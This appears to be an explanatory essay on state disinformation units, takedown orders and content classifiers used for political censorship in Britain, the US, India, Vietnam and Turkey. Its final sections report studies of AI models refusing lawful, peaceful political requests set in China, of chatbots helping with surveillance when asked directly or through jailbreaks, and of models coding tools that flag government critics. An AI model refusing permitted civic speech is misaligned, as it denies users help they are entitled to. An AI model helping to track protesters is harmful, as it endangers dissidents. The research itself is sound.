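The team also has a written compliance policy. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) summarises its main limits:

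- Staff may look only at public material, never at private messages.
- They may not carry out directed surveillance, meaning that they must search for content and can't repeatedly target a person. The same person may still keep turning up in their searches.
- Sustained monitoring of a narrative requires a minister's agreement, which the team obtained for Covid-19 and for Russia's war in Ukraine.
- Staff may not refer content from journalists, political parties or elected officials to platforms.

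These rules would rule out some obvious abuses, such as continuous monitoring of one troublesome MP. Ministerial approval is the weakest of them. It stops a junior official from drifting into political monitoring, but it gives the decision to the people with the most to gain from monitoring their critics. The policy also requires each collection to serve a "legitimate policy objective" of the department, which excludes very little.

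The ban on referrals covers the people best able to defend themselves. It would not protect De Figueiredo and Johnson, an academic and a campaigner, or a nurse with 40 followers. Under another rule, NSOIT now keeps less personal data. This is good for privacy, but it means that subject access requests, which first exposed the CDU, will find less too.

Big Brother Watch reports that government referrals to platforms fell by 95% after it published its investigation in January 2023, and credits its campaign. The group gives no raw counts, and a fall from 2,000 to 100 would matter much more than one from 20 to 1. Other factors could also have reduced referrals. The pandemic was ending, so there were fewer Covid posts to refer, and Twitter had stopped enforcing its Covid misinformation policy two months earlier. Publicity probably made officials more cautious, but nobody can say how much of the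 95% it explains.

The new rules were soon tested. In the summer of 2024 riots followed the killing of three girls in Southport, and UK Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024) confirms that NSOIT's remit covered false claims about the unrest. False rumours about the attacker had helped start the violence, so such claims were a public safety matter. But in August 2025 Big Brother Watch publicised emails that, it said, showed the unit monitoring criticism of "two-tier policing", the charge that police treat some groups more harshly than others. That charge is a political opinion, whatever its merits. If the group's account is right, the rules did not stop the unit from monitoring such opinions during a crisis, when the rules would have been most useful.

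### A data platform and another new centre

NSOIT has also acquired its own software. Big Brother Watch's *Whitehall’s disinformation squad to use AI to identify “problematic” social media posts* (2025) describes the Counter Disinformation Data Platform, an AI tool for monitoring social media, and reports campaigners' fears that officials will use it against critics of Labour's policies. No disclosure has shown what the tool flags, who wrote its criteria or where staff set the thresholds, and it is unclear whether officials were still using it in late 2026.

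The team was still operating in January 2026, when a minister wrote to the Foreign Affairs Committee that the team monitored public sources and might refer harmful narratives to platforms (*Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety*, 2026). Three months earlier, an MP had asked for the team's statutory basis. The minister's reply to UK Parliament described the team's work and its accountability to ministers but named no statute.

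Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, abolished NSOIT's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in his first week and divided its work among three others, as RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* describes. It isn't clear which department is now responsible for NSOIT. In September Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. The RRU had earlier written up Burnham's own opposition to lockdowns.

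Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) reports that the centre still had no defined remit by 19 November. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, has said the government is "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". Hurfurt (2026) of Big Brother Watch replied in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* that officials had made a similar promise about the army's 77th Brigade. They had described its work as international, but its soldiers collected British citizens' tweets about Covid-19 and passed them to the Cabinet Office. Jankowicz (2026) strongly supports the new centre, but in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* she faults Burnham for failing to spell out what it will not do.

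France has a workable model. The deputy head of its agency, Viginum, told the news site The Record that it acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception, and that it doesn't judge whether individual claims are true. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) compares this with the British plan, which goes further by including disruption. A rule based on behaviour would have put everyone in the table above out of scope. But an agency that could look only at foreign activity would often see only half of what was going on. After Southport, only six of the 20 Telegram channels that spread the most riot content were based in the UK, and British users shared much the same material.

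### The American dispute

In the United States, the argument has been more about contacts between federal agencies, platforms and universities, which critics call the "censorship-industrial complex", than about one unit. These critics say that officials got platforms to suppress speech, mostly conservative, that the First Amendment barred the government from suppressing directly.

Some of their evidence is good. During the pandemic, White House staff pressed Facebook repeatedly, and sometimes angrily, over vaccine posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress in August 2024 that senior officials had pressured the company for months over Covid content, including humour and satire, but said the decisions were Meta's own.

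Other parts of the critics' case are much weaker. A 2026 article by Type Investigations and MIT Technology Review traced how the idea of a conspiracy spread. It says the "Twitter Files", internal documents that Elon Musk gave to selected journalists after buying the company, are widely regarded as falling well short of proving one. It also describes Cat Park, a State Department-funded game in which teenagers learn how propaganda works by campaigning against a park for cats. About 100,000 people had played the game, which a critics' group called a scheme to make young people dismiss allegations of corruption as fake news. The article is openly hostile to the critics, and its writers disclose that they have worked on government grants and with a group the critics had attacked. But it concedes that platforms sometimes went too far and that parts of the government encouraged them.

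The dispute over research grants bears most directly on classifiers. In February 2024 a House subcommittee led by the Republican Jim Jordan published a staff report on National Science Foundation (NSF) grants for tools to detect misinformation. The report quoted pitch slides for WiseDex, a grant-funded University of Michigan project, that offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The NSF replied that it doesn't censor and has no role in content policy. WiseDex's developers meant it to help platforms enforce their own rules.

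Funding a detector is different from ordering the removal of a post, and the subcommittee did not show that the government ran any of these tools on Americans' speech. But the developers' good intentions are only limited reassurance, because whoever deploys a tool later could use it for a different purpose.

Researchers make a similar argument about the Election Integrity Partnership, a group led by Stanford and the University of Washington that sent platforms examples of election rumours in 2020. By the partnership's own count, platforms acted on 35% of the links it reported, including 13% that they removed. Most of the others they acted on were labelled. Platforms took no action on the majority of links, which suggests they did not treat the reports as orders. These figures don't rule out pressure in particular cases or make the removals less serious.

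### What Murthy v. Missouri decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials over these contacts. In July 2023 a district judge barred many agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech, and an appeals court later narrowed the order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw the order out by six votes to three.

The majority held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the stake in a case that a person needs before a federal court will hear it. To get an order covering future conduct, a plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict that plaintiff's speech because of a particular official's actions. Past restrictions were weak evidence because platforms had their own reasons to moderate, had sometimes started before the officials contacted them, and often refused the officials' requests. The contacts about Covid had also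 mostly subsided by the time of the suit.

The Court therefore didn't rule that the officials had behaved lawfully, so people who cite *Murthy* as clearing them are wrong. It left open where persuasion becomes coercion and whether anyone in the White House had engaged in coercion. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that officials had plainly coerced Facebook.

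British campaigners have faced a similar obstacle. Big Brother Watch took legal advice on NSOIT's policy and concluded that a challenge had almost no chance unless it could find someone whose speech the unit had censored. When officials' requests and platforms' decisions are both private, people whose posts are removed can rarely prove why. This difficulty protects dishonest officials as well as honest ones facing speculative lawsuits.

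### The United States since 2025

In an order signed on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump accused the previous administration of having "trampled" on free speech. In April the State Department closed its office for tracking foreign disinformation, the successor to a centre that Congress had already defunded. The administration also ended millions of dollars in funding for misinformation research, including many NSF grants. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, had largely wound down in 2024 after subpoenas and lawsuits.

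In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for supporting tougher regulation of platforms. One was Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a London nonprofit that rates websites for disinformation risk. The government didn't need a disinformation unit or a classifier to impose these bans. A judge has since blocked it from enforcing them while the case continues, calling them "likely viewpoint discriminatory". The preliminary ruling suggests the government penalised people for their opinions, which is what the administration accuses its predecessors of doing.

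A former official told Type Investigations that Vice President JD Vance had a State Department team look for European censorship on social media. The team found fewer than ten removals from X, all connected to police investigations of violent extremism. Vance has denied ordering such a report.

### Zignal Labs

Zignal Labs, an American company, sells software that monitors social media, including tools that track disinformation for companies and governments. In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) licensed its software in a five-year deal worth $5.7 million. Zignal claims to process 8 billion posts a day.

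That figure is marketing, but it gives some indication of the method. Having a large language model judge 8 billion posts would cost between $52 million and $98 million a day at the prices Majumdar's team paid for Gemini 3.5. ICE is paying a little over $3,000 a day. Even if Zignal spreads its costs over many customers, it must rely on keywords and small, cheap classifiers for nearly everything. In immigration enforcement, a post flagged by mistake could send officers to the wrong person's home.

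The sale only loosely resembles a tool going to a new kind of customer, because Zignal sold monitoring for several purposes and already had military clients. The public record establishes the licence, the price and the company's claim about capacity. It doesn't show which searches ICE runs or whether ICE uses the disinformation features, and no published case shows the agency using Zignal to find someone because of a political opinion.

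But the worry is plausible. In September 2025, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the administration had unlawfully targeted foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Trial testimony showed that ICE investigators got most of the names they examined from Canary Mission, a website that anonymous activists compile to expose critics of Israel.

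## How do governments get platforms to remove criticism?

Britain's monitoring unit could only refer posts to a platform, which decided whether to act, but many governments can order a platform to act. These governments don't need to build or buy a classifier, because the platform already has the posts, the software and the moderators.

When Meta receives an order, it first checks the content against its own Community Standards and removes anything that breaks them. If the content breaks only local law, Meta may hide it in that country. According to Meta's *Case studies* for August 2026, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator asked the company to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, whose content included political satire and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta removed 92 of them under its own standards and hid the other 91 in Saudi Arabia.

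That split affects any attempt to count state censorship. Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* excludes content Meta removed under its own policies, so its Saudi total should include only the 91 hidden items. The other 92 were also on a prosecutor's list, though they may have genuinely violated Meta's policies.

### Six routes into the system

| Route | What reaches the platform | Usual result |
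|---|---|---|
| Takedown order | A list of posts or accounts, and the law they allegedly break | Hiding in one country, or removal everywhere if they also break the platform's rules |
| Loss of legal immunity | The risk of liability for users' posts after ignoring a notice | Faster compliance and fewer refusals |
| Criminal liability for local staff | A threat against particular employees | Compliance with the disputed order, usually in that country |
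| Threat to slow or block the service | A demand that puts every user in the country at stake | Hiding, or reduced reach |
| Mass reporting | Many complaints that look like those of ordinary users | Removal everywhere, or a suspended account |
| Duty to filter automatically | A banned category, or copies of posts already removed | Automatic removal or hiding, with no further order |

Governments often combine several methods. India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries, for example, require large platforms to employ a compliance officer who lives in the country and is personally liable if the platform fails in its duties. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by Alexei Navalny's supporters from their Russian app stores, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees.

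Mass reporting is the hardest route to trace, since a false complaint looks like any other until someone investigates it. The exiled opposition party Viet Tan complains in *Meta Must Pushback on the Vietnamese Government’s Censorship Demands* that hostile users have manipulated Meta's enforcement with false reports of impersonation and copyright infringement. Viet Tan is an interested party, and its complaint doesn't establish who filed the reports. But in 2021 Meta took down a network in Vietnam that had filed false reports against critics of the government. Removals obtained this way would not appear in statistics on government requests.

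### India's order portal

Indian law offers officials two ways to get content removed. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act of 2000 lets the central government block content on a short list of grounds, under a 2009 procedure that includes safeguards. Section 79 gives platforms "safe harbour", or immunity from liability for what their users post. A platform can lose this immunity if it leaves unlawful material up after the government has notified it, and Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 rules requires platforms to remove such material. The law firm Freshfields says platforms that fail in such duties can also face fines and possibly criminal liability.

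In October 2023 the electronics ministry, MeitY, told central ministries and state governments to use the Section 79 route. According to X's court filings, this gave tens of thousands of officials and police officers the power to issue orders. In 2024 the Home Ministry launched Sahyog, a portal that ministries and local police use to send notices to platforms. *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, traces the portal to a Delhi High Court order about platforms' delays in responding to such requests.

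X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare the portal unlawful. It argued that Section 79 protects platforms and gives officials no power to block content. The Supreme Court had upheld the Section 69A procedure in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, and X said that officials were now using Section 79 to avoid that procedure's safeguards. The government replied that the internet had changed since 2015 and that its officers followed the law. Its examples of unlawful content included "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state", and the second could cover an accurate report on a collapsing hospital.

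On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition, calling Sahyog "an instrument of public good" (quoted in The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*). He held that only citizens can claim the constitutional right to free speech, so X, an American company, could not. He also held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 rules and didn't control how courts read the 2021 rules.

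SFLC.in objects that the relevant sections of the act had not changed since 2015, and that the judge failed to address key arguments from DigiPub, an association of 92 digital news publishers that had joined the case on X's side. The second objection seems especially strong. X's nationality may limit which rights X can invoke, but it does not affect whether a police officer has the power to order a removal.

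### India since the ruling

X and DigiPub have appealed, but no higher court has ruled on Sahyog's legality. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted four challenges in the Karnataka and Bombay high courts while it considers the government's request to transfer them to the Supreme Court, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The stay did not suspend the portal. In September the Bombay court adjourned the comedian Kunal Kamra's case indefinitely, as Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*. X also asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

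Meanwhile, the government has made the rules stricter. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to act on a government or court order, down from 36 (ThePrint, *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*, 2026). In August, officials considered requiring platforms to follow the ministry's advisories or face possible legal action (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). Such a rule would matter most at times like October, when the ministry urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests. The advisory also called for labels and added context, which are milder than removal (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). The same week, officials extended an order against Bitchat, a Bluetooth messaging app, ahead of protests planned for 10 October.

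Some changes help users. In 2025 the government amended Rule 3(1)(d), saying it wanted to add transparency and safeguards, and courts have started to enforce limits on who can send a notice. Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* describes a case in which police in Haryana had a news company's Facebook page blocked without telling the company. The police said that one of the company's directors was accused of extortion and was using the page to intimidate the victim. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside because the officer who sent it was too junior, and held that users must get a copy of any such notice.

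In December the ministry asked platforms to share takedown notices with the users affected. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) notes that the request doesn't cover orders under Section 69A. A rule making advisories binding would strengthen both this request and the one about protests.

### What the Indian figures count

Bar and Bench's *Complied with 91% of 29,118 takedown requests* reports that X told the Karnataka court it had received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49%. X was responding to the judge's finding that it meant to disregard Indian law, so it had reason to emphasise its compliance. According to X's *Information Technology Rules*, the compliance rate combines withheld posts, withheld accounts, and accounts X acted on under its own terms of service, so some of the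 91% may be content that X would have removed anyway.

SFLC.in obtained a far smaller count, 179 notices to nine platforms, through an information request. That count covers only notices sent through Sahyog, whereas X counted government requests by any route. Neither figure shows how many notices concerned criticism. X says in its appeal that police in several states and the railways ministry ordered the removal of news reports, parody and lawful criticism of officials. If so, officials have repurposed a system that the court upheld as a tool against cybercrime.

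Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. In *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, Singh names people and organisations affected by restrictions on Meta's platforms, including the newspaper The Hindu, the fact-checker Mohammad Zubair and the opposition Aam Aadmi Party. The article also describes two notices that X forwarded to Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist, about videos of a Hindu activist and of pilgrims blocking a highway. Police inspectors sent both notices, and Gupta said the inspectors' superiors did not know about them. An inspector ranks well below the level that the Punjab and Haryana court considers necessary for sending such notices.

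### Vietnam and Turkey

Vietnam's demands are more openly political. In August 2026 its Ministry of Public Security asked Meta to restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to activists and political organisations abroad. Meta found that none of the content broke its standards, but it temporarily hid 23 of the pages and profiles in Vietnam.

The ministry also told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, to limit posts about a 2025 traffic incident, and threatened to restrict access to the platform. Meta kept certain topics out of the "Trending Now" list in Vietnam but left the posts in feeds and search results. Someone who had written about the incident would therefore probably never notice the change.

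Meta's *Vietnam* reports that the company restricted over 5,300 items at the request of two ministries in the latest period, apparently the second half of 2025, mostly under laws against distorting facts or insulting reputations. The comparable figure for the first half of 2024 was about 3,200. One of those items was a report that Vietnamese officials had been accused of sexual assault in New Zealand, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024).

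Meta's figures count only what it restricted, so they can't show what share of the ministries' requests it complied with. Global Voices' *How tech companies enable censorship in Vietnam* (2024) reports that the campaign group Legal Initiatives for Vietnam put platforms' compliance consistently above 90%. Compliance with the demand concerning 100 pages was far lower, at 23%, but one case doesn't establish that Meta has become firmer.

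Turkey relies heavily on threatening to slow services down. The October 2022 law that created its disinformation offence also lets the authorities seek a bandwidth cut of up to 90% for a large platform that disobeys removal orders. A cut that large would make a video site useless without formally blocking it.

Compliance figures for Turkey are patchy. Quartz cites an analysis of 971 government demands that Twitter received worldwide between October 2022 and April 2023, most of them from Germany and Turkey. Twitter complied fully with 808 and partly with 154, and there is no record of it refusing any. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, provides a more recent but much smaller sample in *Government takedown demands*. In the first half of 2025, it complied with half of the handful of Turkish demands it received, 76% of Russian ones and 90% of British ones. A high compliance rate doesn't by itself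 show that a government is censoring its critics, since a platform may also comply because the demands are reasonable.

### Orders that become filters

Freedom House's 2023 count of at least 21 countries, which CoPE's developers cited, includes both countries that require platforms to use machine learning and countries that only encourage it. India has since tightened its rules. The 2021 version asked large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find certain material, including exact copies of content they had already removed after a government notice. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* reports that the February amendment dropped the word "endeavour", so platforms must now use these tools.

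An official's notice can serve as a label for a platform's matching software. Once the platform removes a video, the software can find every identical copy, including one posted to criticise the removal. If the original notice was wrong, the software repeats the mistake without another notice.

Meta says that a few countries require it to restrict content automatically and at scale, which raises their restriction totals, though its *How we assess reports of content violating local law* calls this uncommon. A large total could therefore come from a single filtering rule or from thousands of separate orders.

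### Why platforms remove too much

A platform that receives a notice can make two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the post is unlawful, *L* the cost to the platform of leaving an unlawful post up, and *W* the cost of removing a lawful one. Leaving the post up costs *pL* on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Removal is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

The right-hand side works like the threshold τ in a classifier, except that its value depends on the penalties. Suppose an unlawful post left up costs the platform $5,000 in fines and legal fees, while removing a lawful post costs it $10 in lost advertising and goodwill. The threshold is then about 0.002, so the platform saves money by removing any post with more than a 0.2% chance of being unlawful. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 0.5.

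The platform could also pay people to check whether the reported posts are lawful. Suppose it receives notices about 1,000 posts, 400 of them lawful, and each review costs $50 and is right 95% of the time.

| Policy | Lawful posts removed | Unlawful posts left up | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | 400 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Review every post | 20 | 30 | $200,200 |
| Leave everything up | 0 | 600 | $3,000,000 |

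Review would save 380 lawful posts but cost about 50 times as much as removing everything. It would be cheaper only if each wrongful removal cost the platform more than about $526.

A short deadline makes review even less attractive. If reviewers miss the deadline on a tenth of the posts and those posts stay up, the platform also pays for the 60 unlawful ones among them, and the break-even point rises to about $1,270. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, expects short deadlines to push platforms towards automated systems that may remove satire and political commentary.

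The dollar figures are invented, and real platforms don't remove everything governments ask them to. X, for example, did not comply with 2,477 of the Indian requests. But a platform can have this incentive even if nobody there dislikes the government's critics.

There is a good case for removing some content quickly. Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* argues that deepfakes and intimate images spread within minutes and can do irreversible harm. India gives platforms only two hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. A reviewer can often judge those by looking at them, but checking whether a minister took a bribe takes far longer than three hours.

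### When platforms refuse

Platforms say that if they refuse an order, everyone in the country could lose the service. In June 2023 Elon Musk said that if Twitter didn't obey local laws, "we will get shut down". Meta said it restricted the Threads topics to keep the service available in Vietnam. This is a serious argument, because government critics use these platforms too and may have no other way to reach a large audience. Hiding 23 pages probably does less harm than losing Facebook altogether.

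But the same argument could justify hiding all 100. Acting on it also rewards governments for making threats, and outsiders can rarely tell which threats are serious. Blocking a popular service also hurts a government, since businesses depend on the service and users who don't care about politics would be angry.

Platforms can sometimes refuse part of a government's demand. Meta took no action on the other 77 Vietnamese pages and profiles, despite the threat of penalties and restrictions on its services, and it has reported no retaliation so far.

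Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 after it refused to remove passages about the state's alleged links to militant groups in Syria. In December 2019 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression, and access returned the next month with no concession from Wikipedia. But readers in Turkey had gone without the site for nearly three years. Wikipedia also carries no advertising, so it had less revenue to lose than Meta or X would.

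## Whose intent does a content classifier serve?

When Meta hides a page at the request of Vietnam's security ministry, it uses its moderation system to do what the ministry wants, although Meta's own engineers and policy writers shaped that system long before the request. At least six parties can influence what a classifier flags, and they often want different things.

| Party | What it can change | Can it refuse? |
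|---|---|---|
| Designer | Training data, built-in categories, the licence, and whether to release the weights | Yes, but with little effect once others have the weights |
| Labellers | The verdicts from which the model learns | Individually, though an employer can replace them |
| Policy author | The written definition of what to flag | Yes, but someone else can write another |
| Deployer | The choice of model, the policy, the threshold and what follows a flag | Yes, unless a state compels it |
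| The state | The law, and the penalty for disobeying it | It usually gives the orders, though courts may stop it |
| People who post | Their own wording, and where they post | They can appeal or leave, but can seldom opt out |

One body can hold several of these roles. Russia's GRFC wrote the topic list, labelled posts and planned to run the system itself, so the process had no independent party who might object.

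A content classifier keeps applying its designer's choices unless somebody overrides them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba that treats "Politically Sensitive Topics" as a category of unsafe content. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of classifiers for use in Taiwan, examined 21 prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged but the study's annotators had labelled safe. Eighteen were about politics, and many of these were general discussion of public figures. The flags reflected the broad standard that Alibaba's developers had set for political sensitivity more than any technical error. The annotators considered such discussion a normal part of civic life.

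Built-in categories could also lead a deployer who only wants to stop falsehoods to remove other political content by accident. The political section of *SingGuard*'s list of risks includes fabricated claims about the government, but also subversive advocacy, illegal protests and "malicious caricature" of leaders. A deployer who switched on the whole section to stop election rumours might also remove cartoons of the president.

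### The Peer Review accounts

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a case in which these parties clearly disagreed. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users were writing sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media. According to the pitches, the tool would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

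One account used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The model specified most often in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. OpenAI couldn't verify the pitches or see whether anyone had run the code. The tool was built for monitoring from the start, so this isn't a case of repurposing.

OpenAI objected and closed the accounts. The users lost ChatGPT's help with copywriting and coding, but they could still run the tool without it. Meta had designed the model that would process the posts, and it presumably didn't want to help Chinese embassies find protesters. But it had no accounts to close, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computer. The people who labelled Meta's training data had finished their work long before. The protesters probably didn't know the tool existed. If the pitches were true, only the operators and their government customers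 controlled the running system, and they wanted the same thing.

A classifier mainly serves its deployer, or a state that can compel the deployer. Other parties influence the result only as far as the deployer depends on them. For example, a ministry has to consider the designer's views if it rents the model, but not if it has downloaded it.

### The argument that alignment is a censor's toolkit

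In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a similar argument about AI in general. Alignment means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and they argue that its methods work for whoever defines those values. A developer can train a chatbot to withhold bomb-making instructions, and a government could use the same technique to make it withhold the history of a massacre.

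They compare three stages at which someone could take control:

| | Filtering the training data | Post-training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The original training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
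| Depth of effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering removes material before a model trains on it, so the finished model can't repeat a fact missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. Post-training teaches an existing model which answers to prefer and which requests to refuse. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to keep between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

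Run-time controls include hidden instructions and separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. They are quick to change but can have unintended effects. After Elon Musk's company instructed its chatbot Grok to be more "politically incorrect", Grok generated text praising Hitler.

Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

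The first condition would cover a tool that reports protesters to an embassy, though governments can reply that human rights law allows some limits on speech. The second would cover an owner who adjusts a chatbot to promote his own politics, with no government involved, but it is loose enough to fit many commercial decisions that critics dislike. Ball and Hackemann accept that people from different societies will disagree about borderline cases such as hate speech. Their definition is broader than repurposing, since it would also cover a purpose-built system such as Russia's Vepr.

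Ball and Hackemann answer critics on both sides. Some libertarians might want alignment research to stop, since Microsoft doesn't inspect what adults write in Word, and might see jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) as a kind of "freedom insurance", much like a VPN. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned models also do harm, citing suicides linked to chatbots and the help that models could give criminals. They expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less supervision.

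Other critics might think the risk is exaggerated, because governments have other ways to censor AI and democracies have courts and laws to prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann reply that legal protection requires a strong rule of law and a state that can enforce its rules on foreign models. They add that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a company that slanted its own model.

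They say less about what is probably the better objection, that governments have other methods. China keeps Western chatbots out, and Russia has blocked over a million web pages in a year. Alignment methods make censorship cheaper and more precise, but governments can censor a great deal without them.

### Does the argument apply to classifiers?

Most of Ball and Hackemann's examples concern what a chatbot tells its own user, whereas a content classifier labels posts written by people who aren't its users.

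This difference makes run-time control more powerful. Ball and Hackemann call such control superficial because the model still contains the hidden information, which a persistent user may be able to extract. But when a ministry instructs a classifier to flag complaints about hospitals, that information doesn't help the patient who complained. The platform can remove the post as completely as if the ministry had trained the model from scratch. For judging posts, the cheapest stage of control may therefore work about as well as the most expensive one.

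Jailbreaks also offer less protection, because here the censor is the user and wants the model to obey. Someone could hide instructions to the classifier in a post, a trick called prompt injection, but a deployer can check for this too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested whether Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard could tell posts with hidden instructions from ordinary opinions.

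Content classifiers are less dangerous than chatbots as censorship tools in one respect, because deleting public posts leaves more evidence. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, while only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. A censor who quietly reduces the reach of posts instead of deleting them may not leave such evidence.

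Opponents of censorship can also use classifiers. When Meta's Oversight Board studied how chatbots treat political criticism, it used Zentropi's CoPE to sort 13,524 responses into refusals and answers. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), CoPE agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. The Board's experts achieved this by labelling 1,090 responses by hand, then refining a separate set of written instructions for each of seven types of request, and a ministry could follow the same steps to find criticism of its minister.

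### Can a model refuse the job?

A general-purpose chatbot can decline a task. If it reliably refused to help find a government's critics, it would act like a seventh party with its own intent, even though that intent came from its training.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested this with 110 requests for help with surveillance, half in plain language and half written as jailbreaks. They used ChatGPT's public website without logging in, between 2 March and 17 May 2026. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model version serves logged-out users, so the version tested is unknown. One person read every response and recorded whether it gave substantive help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 coded the same responses, and their codings matched the person's between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions.

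ChatGPT helped with 73 of the 110 requests (66.4%). It helped least often with requests on disinformation and censorship, eight of 18 (44.4%). Most of the requests the researchers describe in this group were for producing disinformation, such as fabricated news articles and networks of bots, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would help build a classifier.

The yes-or-no coding also doesn't measure how useful the help was. In one case, ChatGPT declined to explain how to suppress dissidents, then gave a general description, no more informative than a newspaper article, of how a government might combine camera footage, phone records and social media posts.

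Another group asked ChatGPT in plain language for an automated system to monitor journalists and activists. ChatGPT described one that would flag posts mentioning government officials or pending legislation and recommend follow-up actions for each person.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall found that the form of a request strongly affected whether models helped with authoritarian projects. In March 2026 he tested five leading models on 138 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests for authoritarian help, while xAI's Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall gave the models a routine programming job inside software with an obviously authoritarian purpose, all five nearly always did the work. GPT-5.4, for example, added a request-rate limit to a system explicitly set up to flag criticism of government officials.

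Language models scored these results, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgments. Still, the contrast is large, and a real censor's programmers would mostly make routine requests.

### When refusal serves a state

Liu and colleagues studied when models refuse requests from citizens rather than governments. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions, for a total of 216. The versions differed only in place names and the word for the government, so the same petition might be set in Beijing, Washington or an invented city. Some requests involved organising other people, while others only expressed an opinion. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models explicitly refused in English.

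| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors care more about whether a post could bring people together than about whether it criticises the authorities. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, so they blocked more than that finding would predict.

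Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. Their broader comparison of political and non-political refusals was inconclusive, although *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, reports much higher refusal rates in Chinese models.

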